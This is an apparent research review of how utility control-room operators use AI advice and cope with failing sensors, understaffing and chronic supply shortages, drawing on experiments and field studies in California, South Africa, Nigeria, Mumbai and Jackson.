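People with AI advice reported a lower workload and scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant is doing and where it is heading. (The paper's abstract reports that awareness rose, but its detailed comparison shows the reverse.) Their gaze stayed longer on each point and moved more slowly, and their pupils were smaller, which Abbas and colleagues take as a sign that the task felt less demanding or less engaging. The smartwatch data were harder to interpret because skin conductance was higher but pulse was lower. These are all differences between averages, and Abbas and colleagues did not test whether they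 could be due to chance.

Amazu and colleagues found that lower awareness and higher workload both predicted errors. AI advice could therefore remove one cause of error while adding to another, which would fit the unchanged error rates, though neither paper tested this explanation. A nuclear experiment that Abbas and colleagues summarise had a more favourable result. With software that helped them choose the right procedure for an abnormal event, 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and decided 25 per cent faster.

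Eye tracking also showed that participants given AI advice looked at it more than at the full procedures. One participant followed only the AI, another used only the procedures, and a third compared the two. Participants who thought it was important to validate the advice opened more process displays and looked at them for longer. They had time to do this because each exercise lasted 15 to 18 minutes and had one underlying fault.

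A control room might estimate operators' workload from its own logs, without wearable devices. Amazu and colleagues' Bayesian network used such logs to predict whether a participant would fail, with 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 72 per cent for always predicting success. The number of alarms was the best predictor, which is a weakness for a degraded utility because chattering sensors would raise the count even on an easy shift. The model would also need retraining on local records of real mistakes.

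Neither paper tested what people do when the advice is wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as human error. Their system did check its recommendations by comparing the output of two models. A reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, calculated an exact control setting, and an influence diagram, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, supplied a range. If the setting fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. This should stop some strange recommendations, but a false reading fed to both models could shift the setting and the range together.

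### Which instrument failures people notice

*Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025) reviews experiments and plant events involving unreliable instruments. Much of the research it covers is at least 20 years old, and almost none involves machine learning. The review is still the best source on how people cope when a control room gives them wrong information about the plant.

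The most realistic experiment in the review took place at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme. Two power plant crews each worked through five simulated accidents, one with sound instruments and four with missing or false readings. The crews noticed the bad instruments in most scenarios. Typically someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. In some cases the reading had failed to change after the crew did something with a predictable effect, such as opening a valve.

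When the crews missed a failure, they were concentrating on the details of a procedure or on parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed instrument. When they noticed a failure, they still lost time and were confused at first. Instrument failures also led crews into the wrong procedures. The operators said they trusted the displays less when readings were false than when readings were missing. Only two crews took part, so these observations do not establish how often such problems occur.

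False readings are hardest to spot when they make physical sense. Consider a water tank with a level sensor and a meter on the outlet, but no meter on the inlet. The software calculates the inflow:

inflow = outflow + tank area × rate of change in level

Suppose the tank has an area of 100 square metres, and water flows in and out at 50 cubic metres an hour. The level is steady, but the sensor's reading drifts upwards by 10 centimetres an hour, so the software calculates an inflow of 50 + 100 × 0.1 = 60 cubic metres an hour. On the operator's screen, the tank appears to be filling because more water is entering than leaving, and nothing on the screen contradicts this. A meter on the inlet would still read 50, which would show that the sensor was faulty.

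Reising and Sanderson had 44 college students diagnose faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Some students had a conventional diagram of the plant, and others had a graphic display designed to show how the measurements relate to one another. Each type of display either used a full set of sensors or used fewer sensors and calculated part of the information. Students correctly diagnosed fewer than half of the faults with every combination except the graphic display with the full set of sensors. The graphic display with fewer sensors gave the worst results.

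Graphic displays can also magnify the effect of a small failure. Moray and colleagues tested a display that combined 35 sensors into a single shape, and found it very hard to interpret when one sensor failed. On ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings would have remained usable. An AI recommendation also condenses many readings into one output, and it may be worse because it has no shape that a bad reading could visibly distort.

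#### How operators compensate

St-Cyr and Vicente studied longer exposure to bad sensors, using a simulated system that heats water in two tanks. In one experiment, 20 students each completed 110 trials. For the first 60 trials, the sensors had an ordinary amount of random error, or noise, which the researchers then raised in steps to ten times that level. As the noise grew, the students took longer to bring the system to a steady state, and the delay was greater for those with a graphic display than for those with a plain one.

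In a separate experiment, the researchers added noise to only some of the sensors, which is more realistic. Performance suffered with the graphic display but not with the plain one. Students who had relied on the graphic patterns changed their control strategy as the noise distorted those patterns. This adjustment is useful, and it suggests that people who work with bad sensors learn to compensate for them. It also means that users may stop paying attention to a display or an AI tool just when its designers expect it to help most.

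#### When the failure has no symptom

Alarm and sensor failures have also misled operators outside the laboratory, in plant events described by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In one, a computerised alarm panel locked up and the crew did not know for over an hour. An operator discovered it only because a separate printer had recorded an alarm that the panel had not shown. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, a failed position sensor showed a relief valve as closed when it had stuck open, and the operators were surprised when the temperature rose. The silent alarms in Ohio and the wrongly displayed valve at Milford Haven were the same kinds of failure.

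Slow data can also lead operators to overcorrect. During an upset at a chemical plant, an overloaded control system stopped updating its screens. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for the display to respond, until the valves were fully open or fully shut. This made the upset worse and led to an emergency shutdown. A utility with a weak radio link has the same risk whenever an operator or an AI tool acts again before the first action shows on the screen.

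### Judging a model without feedback

Operators can sometimes test an instrument, but they rarely learn whether a recommendation was right. Researchers define appropriate reliance as following a system's advice when it is at least as capable as the person, and following one's own judgement when it is less capable. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that people must therefore recognise which of the two is the case, often when the data are unlike any the system has processed before.

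Research on that problem grew around 2021. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under covariate shift, a particular form of distribution shift. If x is the information a model receives and y is the correct answer, covariate shift means that

P(x) changes, but P(y | x) stays the same.

In covariate shift, a model is given unfamiliar cases, but the relation between the information and the answer still holds. An example is a maintenance model trained only on pumps overhauled every two years, then used to assess a pump that has gone four years without an overhaul. Liu, Lai and Tan studied AI advice on out-of-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike the training data.

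When a level sensor drifts, a reading of four metres no longer means what it did during training, so the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts also changes. The case may not look unusual, because four metres is a familiar reading. Research on how people react to unfamiliar cases therefore applies better to ageing equipment than to bad telemetry.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people judge a model when nobody tells them whether it is right. In three experiments, online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, then saw the model's answer and made a final choice.

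In the first experiment, people made 30 predictions. The first 20 were cases that earlier volunteers had felt sure about. The researchers arranged for the model to agree with the usual human answer in 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these cases, and measured how willing people were to follow the model in the last ten. The more the model had agreed with people, the more they relied on it. Some of the first 20 were cases that most people confidently got wrong, so people could come to trust a model because it made the same mistakes they did.

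In the second experiment, people learned after the opening cases that the model had been right either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Once they knew this figure, they relied mostly on it, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer mattered. In the third experiment, people relied less on a model that contradicted them on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where it agreed with them.

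When telemetry is poor, agreement with the tool could badly mislead a dispatcher, because the tool will seem more reliable each time both draw the same conclusion from the same stale reading. Publishing the tool's accuracy could correct this only if the records used to calculate it were reliable. In the earlier example, the utility planned for 880 MW when customers wanted 1,000, yet its forecast matched the records every evening, so a dispatcher there would have seen a perfect accuracy score.

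### Richer displays and wrong advice

One popular remedy is to show people more of the basis for the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. The participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and three car experts had decided the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

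Each participant judged 16 cars and saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. Some people in each half received written explanations.

The separate verdicts made people more willing to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. People who saw them followed the AI in 74.7 per cent of cases when it was right, compared with 69.8 per cent among people who saw only the overall verdict. When the AI was wrong, they overrode it in 35.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.9 per cent. Explanations also raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Their effect on overrides of wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance, and they did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad.

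Accepting more of the advice still meant slightly better decisions, because the advice was usually right. Correct decisions rose from 61.8 per cent with the overall verdict alone to 66.9 per cent with both explanations and separate verdicts added. Most of that increase came with the explanations, and the separate verdicts had no statistically significant effect on total accuracy. Every group would have done better by always following the AI, which would have made 75 per cent of decisions correct. About two-thirds of overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong decision.

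This balance depends on how good the AI is. If a is the share of advice that is correct, the measured rates give these totals:

correct decisions with the overall verdict only = 0.698 × a + 0.419 × (1 − a)

correct decisions with separate verdicts = 0.747 × a + 0.358 × (1 − a)

| Share of advice that is correct | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
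| 75% (the experiment) | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| 30% | 50.3% | 47.5% |

The richer display helps only when the advice is right more than about 55 per cent of the time. Below that, it makes decisions worse. Only the 75 per cent row comes from the experiment. The other rows assume that people would keep accepting and rejecting advice at the same rates. People would probably become more sceptical if they found out how bad the advice was, but under persistent degradation they might not find out. A utility could therefore test a display while its model is working well, see better decisions, and keep the display as the model deteriorates.

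The separate verdicts had a detectable effect on people's decisions only when the photographs and specifications pointed to the same answer. People took this agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often when the two disagreed. Ignoring disagreement was therefore harmless in this experiment. It would matter in the tank example, where a disagreement between the inlet meter and the calculated inflow is the only sign of the faulty sensor. We don't know whether trained operators would use such a conflict better than the car buyers did, though the Halden crews often managed to use one.

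Mishra and colleagues also cite earlier research in which reliance depended more on whether people could verify a claim themselves than on whether they had an explanation. This fits the container experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which most people checked doubtful alarms when they could do so quickly and accurately. If an AI recommends a power cut, for example, a call to the substation can show that its explanation is wrong, even if the explanation is persuasive.

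### How reliance changes over months

The median session in the used-car experiment lasted 17 minutes, but a dispatcher might use a tool for years and become complacent, lose patience with it or learn when it tends to fail. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. More than half of the trials were in medicine.

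Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial should separate. A hypothetical group of dispatchers, observed in the sixth month of a trial, shows how they work:

| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Using it for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it since month one | 84% |
| Used it since month one, but have just lost it | 72% |

- The immediate effect compares first-time users with people who never had the tool: 88 − 80 = +8 points.
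- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users: 84 − 88 = −4 points.
- The global effect compares long-term users with people who never had the tool: 84 − 80 = +4 points. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it: 72 − 80 = −8 points.

A single session measures something close to the immediate effect. In this example, it would show a gain of eight points when the utility would get only four. The skilling effect matters even more in a degraded system, where the tool or its data will often be unavailable. If that happened one day in three, the loss on those days would cancel the gain on the others, leaving the dispatchers no better off than if they had never had the tool.

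To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access at different times for the rest. The common alternative, randomly switching the tool on or off for each decision, gives biased results if earlier use affects later decisions.

Their design would be hard to use in a control room. It assumes that giving the tool to one person does not affect another's decisions, but dispatchers on the same shift talk to one another. Researchers would have to assign the tool to whole control rooms instead, and few utilities have enough of them. The algorithm must also stay unchanged throughout the experiment, but a model on a deteriorating grid might need continual recalibration.

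### From single faults to constant ones

None of these experiments combined bad data, time pressure and understaffing. None gave people wrong AI advice while their instruments were failing, either:

| Experiment | Participants | False or noisy readings | Wrong AI advice | Time pressure | Understaffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant, Amazu and colleagues | Mostly students | No | No | Yes | No |
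| Nuclear accidents at Halden | Professional crews | Yes | No AI advice | Yes | No |
| Pasteurisation plant, Reising and Sanderson | Students | Yes | No AI advice | Not tested | No |
| Heated water tanks, St-Cyr and Vicente | Students | Yes | No AI advice | Not tested | No |
| Speed dating, Lu and Yin | Online workers | No | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Used cars, Mishra and colleagues | Online volunteers | No | Yes | No | No |

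The combination of understaffing, bad telemetry and time pressure matters because each can remove a defence against the others. The Halden crews caught false readings by discussing them with colleagues, comparing instruments, and operating equipment to see whether the reading responded. Understaffing leaves no colleagues to consult, bad telemetry leaves no other instruments to compare, and time pressure leaves no time to try a valve and wait. If each method independently caught half of all false readings, one in eight would get past all three, but half would get through if only one method were left. Adding up the effects measured in separate experiments could therefore underestimate the danger.

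The difference between volunteers and professionals is harder to judge. Experienced operators know more about how their plant should behave, so they should be better at spotting advice that makes no sense, and mistakes have real consequences for them. But the professional Halden crews still missed some failures. Absorption in a procedure probably affects experts as much as students. The findings about speed dates and used cars are less safe to apply to operators, because those participants had little expertise to check the model's answer against and nothing to lose by accepting it.

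Operators used to constant faults may cope better or worse than participants who faced a single fault. In most of the experiments, the instruments were trustworthy until the researchers interfered, so participants had good reason to believe them. An operator who has worked with failing sensors for years knows which ones to doubt. When St-Cyr and Vicente added noise to selected sensors, students who used the graphic display changed their control strategy during a single experiment, and an operator in a degraded control room has far longer to adapt. But that knowledge covers familiar faults. Someone who has learned to ignore a sensor that always reads high may also ignore it when it is right, and a new AI tool trained on data from that sensor would not account for the operators' habit of ignoring it.

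No experiment varied the number of people on shift, which is the largest gap in this research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review does describe a relevant observation from a training simulator, where crews used software that guided them through emergency procedures and did much of the checking. One or two people could then do work that had taken three, which left the supervisor free to plan. When the software failed during an exercise, the crews went back to paper procedures, and the work needed three people again. They managed the change well, partly because they were new to the software and still familiar with the paper procedures. A utility that had used such software to run a shift with one person would not have the three people needed when it failed.

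## Field studies of control rooms working under chronic shortage

Nobody has run an experiment in which operators manage a supply shortage for months, but researchers have studied a control room where this happened. Schulman and Roe's *High Reliability Management* draws on long observation to examine how the people running California's grid kept most of the power on during the electricity shortage of 2000 and 2001. Most of what is known about South African control rooms comes from official rules, press visits and surveys.

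### California's control room in 2000 and 2001

California had broken up an industry in which one company generated, carried and sold electricity. The new grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), had to balance supply and demand using power stations that other companies owned.

A reporter for PBS's *Power Play in California* visited the California ISO control room during the state's electricity crisis. The staff there monitored 85 per cent of the state's power needs. California ISO was supposed to buy electricity only in emergencies, but was buying 25 to 35 per cent of the state's supply, minute by minute and at very high prices. Sellers doubted that the utilities could pay them. Some staff had developed high blood pressure, and the lead generation dispatcher, Jim Fee, described the work as always tense.

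The operators cut off fewer people than the crisis's reputation suggests. *Systems that Should Have Failed* (de Bruijne and van Eeten) reports that rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for a total of 27 hours, although reserves fell to 1.5 per cent on 125 days. The electricity withheld would have supplied the state's homes for at most an hour. Outages stayed within the range that had been normal for the utilities before the break-up.

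This surprised researchers because the two main theories of reliability predicted worse results. Normal accident theory holds that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can prevent. High reliability theory explains how some organisations avoid such failures, but it is based mainly on studies of organisations that had firm control over their own equipment. California's grid was complicated, and nobody controlled all of it.

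Outage totals can stay the same even as the safety margin shrinks, though, because they don't include near misses. De Bruijne and van Eeten also found more overloaded high-voltage lines and more rule violations, which they took as signs that the grid was running closer to failure.

De Bruijne (2006), in *Networked reliability*, reconstructed the crisis in more detail and similarly concluded that reliability increasingly depended on what control rooms did in real time. De Bruijne, van Eeten, Roe and Schulman worked and published together, so their accounts are one body of research on one control room and do not independently confirm each other.

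### Four ways of keeping the grid running

Roe and Schulman distinguish four "performance modes" by how unstable conditions are and how many options operators have. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), a paper from their research, summarises them.

Suppose a grid loses a 600 MW generator just before the evening peak. If it has 3,000 MW to spare and nothing else is wrong, the operator starts a reserve unit kept for such an event, which is called just-in-case operation. If demand is also swinging and a line has failed, the operator may have to combine some hydropower, an import and a load reduction from a willing factory, which is called just-in-time operation.

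On a worse evening, the only remaining generator is overdue for repair, and the operator asks the plant to keep it running until the peak passes. This just-for-now operation solves the immediate problem but can make the next one worse. If that generator fails too, the operator orders every region to cut a set amount of load, without negotiation. Roe and Schulman call this just-this-way operation.

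| Mode | Conditions | Main danger | What decision support would need to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-case | Stable, many options | Complacency | Forecasts and plans that operators have time to check |
| Just-in-time | Unstable, many options | Misjudgement under time pressure | A current list of what is really available |
| Just-for-now | Unstable, few options | Quick fixes that use up later options | The later cost of each fix, and a record of those still in place |
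| Just-this-way | Few options left, so operators impose stability | People not complying | A simple allocation, and confirmation that each region has made its cut |

The last column is an inference from the four modes, since the research was about operators, not AI. It suggests that one tool would not serve all four well. A program that searches thousands of combinations for the cheapest is useful when the operator has that many options, but an operator with two options needs to know whether either will work.

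Operators normally move between modes and leave just-for-now as soon as they can, but under persistent degradation they may be unable to leave it. Eskom ran a whole power system in just-for-now mode by postponing maintenance for years, keeping each plant running one more week at a time. In Ciego de Ávila, dispatchers worked in just-this-way mode every day. Their rota restored some stability by cutting customers off on a predictable schedule. When the shortage of March 2026 made a stable rotation practically impossible, the dispatchers could no longer work in that mode either.

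For the public, the crisis begins when the power goes off. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* argues that it begins earlier for operators, when they run out of options or can no longer recognise what the system is doing. Trouble with a forecasting program several days before a storm can therefore start the control room's crisis. A utility that counts only outages will miss this, and a tool that performs well by that measure may be using up the operators' last options.

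Managers can make a problem worse if they arrive late and impose a simple explanation or a rigid rule. Operators can reverse an instruction to a generator within minutes, but a rule from senior management tends to stay in place. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, the head of the local utility's distribution unit explained its successful recovery by saying that "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way." This is one manager's recollection of a success, and supervisors who stayed away from a failing control room would probably judge that choice differently.

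### What the operators trusted

De Bruijne and van Eeten found that control rooms relied less on written procedures and more on experience as conditions became less predictable. They drew on more than 130 interviews and extensive observation in electricity, water and telecommunications. Procedures cover situations that someone has analysed beforehand. In other situations, following them can reduce reliability, so operators have to learn when to depart from them.

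*A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* describes control room operators recognising a pattern and matching it to one of many remembered scenarios. They do not work out each problem from the physics of the grid or simply repeat what worked last time. A dispatcher might recognise a hot afternoon with low hydropower and a line out in the north, and remember which two generators respond quickly in those conditions. The method depends on having seen similar situations before.

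When the formal market or chain of command was too slow, operators also telephoned people they knew at other companies and made deals. These calls gave them information that did not appear on their screens and options that no procedure listed. Support staff gathered around the control room to help.

Some other adaptations are harder to judge. Operators experimented on the live system, and organisations gradually adjusted their reliability standards to the new conditions. De Bruijne and van Eeten count both among the reasons the service held up. But changing a standard can also conceal decline. If a grid operator has trouble keeping a 7 per cent reserve and lowers the requirement to 5 per cent, violations fall even though the grid has not improved. The same change could be sensible if the old requirement was arbitrary, but it is impossible to tell from the violation record alone.

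The Californian experience carries over only partly to Cuba or Ukraine. Telephoning for help works only if someone has power to sell, and California had neighbours with power and enough money to buy it, at least for a time. It could also add support staff. The pattern recognition probably does carry over, because operators everywhere learn from the system they run. What they learn may not fit a new AI tool, which may not account for, say, a power station that operators know always delivers 50 MW less than it promises.

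### Software that needed operators to correct it

California ISO introduced new dispatch software in October 2004, after the crisis, to reduce the need for dispatchers' judgement. The software looked for the cheapest way to correct imbalances between supply and demand and sent instructions to generators every five minutes. *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a set of presentation slides by Schulman (2015), describes what happened.

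The first errors were obvious. In one case the software dispatched 5 million megawatts, many times the whole state's demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the reasoning behind some instructions. Generators received more erratic orders, and their operators complained.

The dispatchers worked around the software by changing the load forecast entered into it. In a simplified example, they expect demand of 30,000 MW but have noticed that generators keep delivering 200 MW less than the software assumes. They enter a forecast of 30,200 MW, so the software orders another 200 MW and the grid balances. The software engineers then used the dispatchers' corrections to tune the program.

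This workaround was effective oversight of a kind, because people who understood the grid changed what the software did. But it would be almost invisible in the records, since the log would show a forecast and an instruction that the operators had accepted. A researcher counting rejected recommendations would conclude that the operators always complied, and anyone training a new model on the forecasts would mistake a deliberate correction for an expectation about demand. The workaround also requires operators to know the direction and rough size of the error, which becomes difficult when they cannot follow the software's logic.

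A later system automated a day-ahead market with 3,000 pricing points and included a state estimator, the type of program that failed at MISO in 2003. California ISO introduced the whole system at once, which made it hard to go back to the old way of working if part of it failed. The system responded faster than its predecessor, but operators needed longer to find the cause of a bad instruction.

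One operator told Schulman that the system "squeezes every megawatt out" and left nothing to help with except the reserves. Another said that a difference of one megawatt, too small for an operator to detect, could now have large effects. The project's managers had predicted that the control room would rise to the occasion. The operators agreed that it had, but said the effort had gone on too long and taken too much of their attention.

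These comments are strong evidence of how the change felt to experienced operators, but they do not show whether the grid became less reliable. The slides contain no error rates or comparison with earlier years. In *Reliable Infrastructure* (2021), a letter to the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Roe argues that premature software has plagued control rooms for decades and that operators will always need workarounds. Roe has spent a career studying operators, but this is an opinion, and operators would have had less to report about software that caused no trouble.

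According to Schulman, automation tends to improve reliability when there are few things to control, the system varies little, and fast action comes with fast feedback. It adds risk when there are many things to control, conditions vary widely, and predicting the system takes experience. A grid with failing plants and delayed telemetry mostly fits the second description. But a fixed rota involves few decisions, so software that carries out the switching might be safer than software that decides which generators to run, provided someone can confirm that each switch has moved.

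### South Africa's 16 stages

South Africa's System Operator runs the national grid from Eskom's control centre and decides when to shed load and how much. It declares an emergency and announces a load-shedding stage. Control rooms in Eskom's distribution business and in the municipalities then disconnect customers according to published schedules.

The rules are in a national code, NRS 048-9, whose third edition is *Electricity Supply — Quality of Supply* (2024) from NERSA, the country's energy regulator. The System Operator must first call on its power stations, then on customers with contracts to reduce their load, then on voluntary savings. If these are not enough, it orders load shedding, which control rooms have 30 minutes to complete. If that is too slow, national control opens circuit breakers itself. If there is no time for that, automatic relays disconnect customers in less than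 a second.

The third edition raised the number of stages from eight to 16. Polity, a South African news site, reported these figures from the regulator's briefing:

| Stage | Share of load cut | Time without power in every 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 12 hours |
| 8 | 40% | 16 hours |
| 16 | 80% | 32 hours |

Each stage therefore cuts another 5 per cent of the load and adds two hours without power. The figures fit a rota in which the utility divides customers into 16 blocks and cuts one more block at each stage, so that six blocks are off at any moment at Stage 6 and all 16 are off all the time at Stage 16. The remaining 20 per cent of the load presumably belongs to customers outside the rota, who include large users that reduce their own consumption. If these users cannot go straight down to essential needs, the code lets them cut 10 per cent for every two stages, up to half their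 load at Stage 10.

An operator can check any recommendation in seconds with simple arithmetic. If demand is 30,000 MW, each stage of load shedding removes about 1,500 MW, so a shortfall of 4,000 MW needs Stage 3, which removes about 4,500 MW. If a tool recommended Stage 6, the operator would know that the recommendation needed explaining, even without understanding how the tool worked.

#### Did the new stages reduce human error?

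Before 2024, operators had no firm guidance beyond Stage 8 and would have had to rely on their own judgment. Vally Padayachee, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said at the briefing that this was risky because people under stress make more mistakes. Padayachee said planning for every level up to Stage 16 had "significantly mitigated the propensity of human error".

The code's foreword gives the reasons for the new edition as experience with the earlier editions, extensive use of Stages 5 and 6, and comments from utilities and customers. It does not mention human error. Nobody has tested Padayachee's explanation, but it is reasonable and agrees with the New Zealand case, where staff improvised with a tool they hardly knew. However, the new stages may stay as unfamiliar as New Zealand's national calculation was, because Eskom had not used even Stage 8 when NERSA approved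 the code, and a NERSA official called Stage 16 "highly unlikely".

Operators also keep considerable discretion. The System Operator can tell particular control centres to depart from the schedule, and the code does not limit any action the System Operator considers necessary to prevent a national blackout. Under the new edition, operators no longer need to invent a rota during an emergency.

The code also allows the System Operator to hold one stage for several days and absorb smaller changes with its reserves. This gives customers and municipal control rooms some predictability, and it would have helped on the Saturday night when the stages changed faster than cities could follow, but it also means that some customers lose power when the grid could have supplied them. A tool that minimised the electricity withheld would recommend changing the stage more often, and a dispatcher might rightly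 reject that recommendation.

By mid-November 2026, South Africa had gone about a year and a half without load shedding, so its operators have little need for any of the stages for now. This brings back Bainbridge's problem of lost practice. The operators who managed Stage 6 learned by doing it repeatedly, but their successors will have only drills to learn from.

### Safety rules during load shedding

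Senosi (2025) surveyed 156 employees and 37 managers in Eskom's transmission division for *The influence of South African electrical transmission operational management*, a master's study at the University of the Witwatersrand. The staff described how the shortage affected working practice.

| | Employees | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of safety protocols | 85% | 90% |
| Rated communication as effective | 70% | 75% |

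Only 70 per cent consistently followed the protocols during load shedding. Among employees, 35 per cent said leaders had limited involvement and 40 per cent considered the training ineffective. Senosi recommends writing protocols for crises and running drills based on realistic scenarios.

The survey cannot show that load shedding caused the gap between knowing the rules and following them, though such a gap is plausible in a division under pressure. Testing this would require asking the same questions during normal supply, when some employees probably skip steps too. People also tend to overstate how well they follow rules, so the true figure could be below 70 per cent. The questions covered injuries and safe working across the whole division, but not whether dispatchers checked their software's output.

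Still, if two in five employees found the existing training ineffective, a utility could not assume that a short course on a new AI tool would teach them when to distrust its advice.

### Running Nigeria's grid by telephone

A California dispatcher used the telephone to supplement what the screen showed, but controllers in Nigeria have often had only the telephone. SCADA has covered at most part of Nigeria's national grid, as in Pakistan, so staff have had to call power stations and substations for readings.

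If one controller has to call 30 stations and each call takes two minutes, a full round takes an hour. By the last call, the first reading is nearly an hour old, so the total combines readings taken at different times. Three controllers sharing the calls could finish in 20 minutes. Both are too slow to stop a sudden failure on a grid that can collapse in seconds, but they may be fast enough to plan the evening's load shedding.

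During a collapse in December 2006, calls went unanswered. When a call goes unanswered, the line may be dead, the station may have nobody on shift, or the operator may be too busy with the emergency to pick up. Each case needs a different response, and a controller who hears only ringing cannot tell which to choose. A missing reading would pose the same problem for decision support unless its designers had made it report the gap instead of filling it with an estimate.

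#### Where to put a few good sensors

Engineers have proposed getting more from a small number of sensors on Nigeria's high-voltage network by choosing their locations carefully. The usual candidate is a phasor measurement unit, which measures voltage and current many times a second and stamps each reading with a precise time. A unit at one substation also reveals the voltage at the neighbouring ones:

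voltage at the neighbour = voltage here − line impedance × current in the line

Impedance is the line's opposition to the current, and engineers know it from the line's design. The planner therefore looks for the smallest set of locations where every substation either has a unit or is next to a substation that has one.

In a row of six substations, sensors at the second and fifth are enough, because each covers its own substation and the two next to it. Buying two sensors instead of six is an attractive saving for a utility with little money.

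But if the second unit fails, half the row can no longer be seen. To survive the loss of any one unit, each substation must be covered by two units. The substations at the ends have only one neighbour each, so the first, second, fifth and sixth must all have units, and so must one of the middle pair. This raises the number of units needed from two to five.

The cheapest arrangement for observing the grid is therefore a poor one for checking the readings, because with two units no substation has a second reading to compare with the first. A utility that can afford three or four units would do well to put the extra ones where a false reading would do the most harm, even though they would not extend the area it can observe. The calculation also assumes that the lines in the model are in service, which is worth confirming by telephone on a neglected grid.

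### Meters and valve workers in Mumbai

The anthropologist Nikhil Anand spent long periods with residents and municipal engineers in Mumbai and described the city's water supply in *Hydraulic City* (2017). Most neighbourhoods receive water for only a few hours a day. Workers travel around the city opening and closing valves by hand to send water to one area after another, much as Ciego de Ávila's dispatchers rotated electricity.

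To work out where the water went, the engineers checked the meter readings against what the valve workers knew from years of experience with particular pipes. The Halden crews caught false readings in a similar way, but they compared instruments with each other.

A meter can stick or drift, and a worker may remember how a pipe behaved before it was repaired. Workers may also have reasons to favour one account, since water is scarce and residents press them for more. Comparing meter readings with workers' accounts is useful because their errors have different causes, so both are unlikely to be wrong in the same way at the same time.

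If Mumbai introduced a tool that recommended valve settings from meter data alone, the city would lose that comparison unless workers could challenge the recommendations. For that, someone would have to record their objections and have the authority to act on them. A valve worker's report that a street is dry is also evidence about the forecast, as were the New Zealand distributors' reports to Transpower that their load was already far below the limit.

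### Staffing and maintenance in Jackson

Jackson, the capital of Mississippi, had ageing water treatment plants and too few people to run and maintain them. The US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the system in early 2020 and found that it was short of qualified operators and that staff had not repaired or calibrated water-quality monitors. The agency issued an emergency order that March. In late August 2022 the main treatment plant failed, and about 150,000 people lost reliable running water.

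The agency was building a case for enforcement, so its findings list what was wrong but not how the operators kept the plants running for more than two years after the inspection. No researcher seems to have sat with the operators, as Schulman and Roe did with California's dispatchers, and asked which instruments they still trusted.

An operator who doubts an online monitor usually takes a sample and tests it by hand. That takes a qualified person away from the controls, and Jackson did not have enough qualified people. An AI tool reading the same uncalibrated monitors would have needed more of these checks from the same few people.

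## AI advice in use in utilities and clinics

No published study appears to have measured how operators respond to AI advice during rolling blackouts. Eskom has had both rolling blackouts and AI tools, but its publications describe only the tools' purpose and test scores, not what staff did with the advice. Researchers have observed people using AI advice in a well-resourced Dutch control room and in clinics in Thailand and Kenya.

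### Eskom's warnings of fire and lightning

A fire under a high-voltage line can make the air conductive enough for current to jump to the ground, which is called a flashover. Protection equipment then disconnects the line. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Fire Alarms from Orbit*, Eskom had 35 line faults on one day in 2002, and Cape Town lost its supply after two fires 295 kilometres apart disabled two major lines.

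Eskom has since built two AI models to warn of such trips on the roughly 436-kilometre line between its Alpha and Beta substations. As the Eskom engineer van Rooyen explained in *Emerging Technologies and Use Cases* (2024), the first is a neural network trained on more than 2,000 data points to predict whether a fire will cause an outage. The second is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and was trained on more than a million data points to predict whether a cluster of lightning strikes can cause one. Both are meant to give staff an early warning and inform their decisions.

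The slides give the fire model a "precision" of 94 per cent and a "selectivity" of 62.5 per cent. The lightning model scored 73 and 75 per cent. The accompanying tables do not label which axis is the prediction and which is the outcome, so the scores have several possible meanings. The difference matters because few fires are dangerous. Frost, Vosloo and Meeuwis, in *Development of a Fire-Induced Flashover Probability Index (FIFPI) for Eskom Transmission Lines*, cite studies in which 2 to 4 per cent of fires near the lines caused a flashover. For 1,000 fires, of which 40 would trip the line, the fire model's scores could mean any of these:

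| Possible meaning of the two scores | Dangerous fires flagged | Dangerous fires missed | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 94% of dangerous fires, dismisses 62.5% of harmless ones | 38 | 2 | 360 | 9% |
| Dismisses 94% of harmless fires, flags 62.5% of dangerous ones | 25 | 15 | 58 | 30% |
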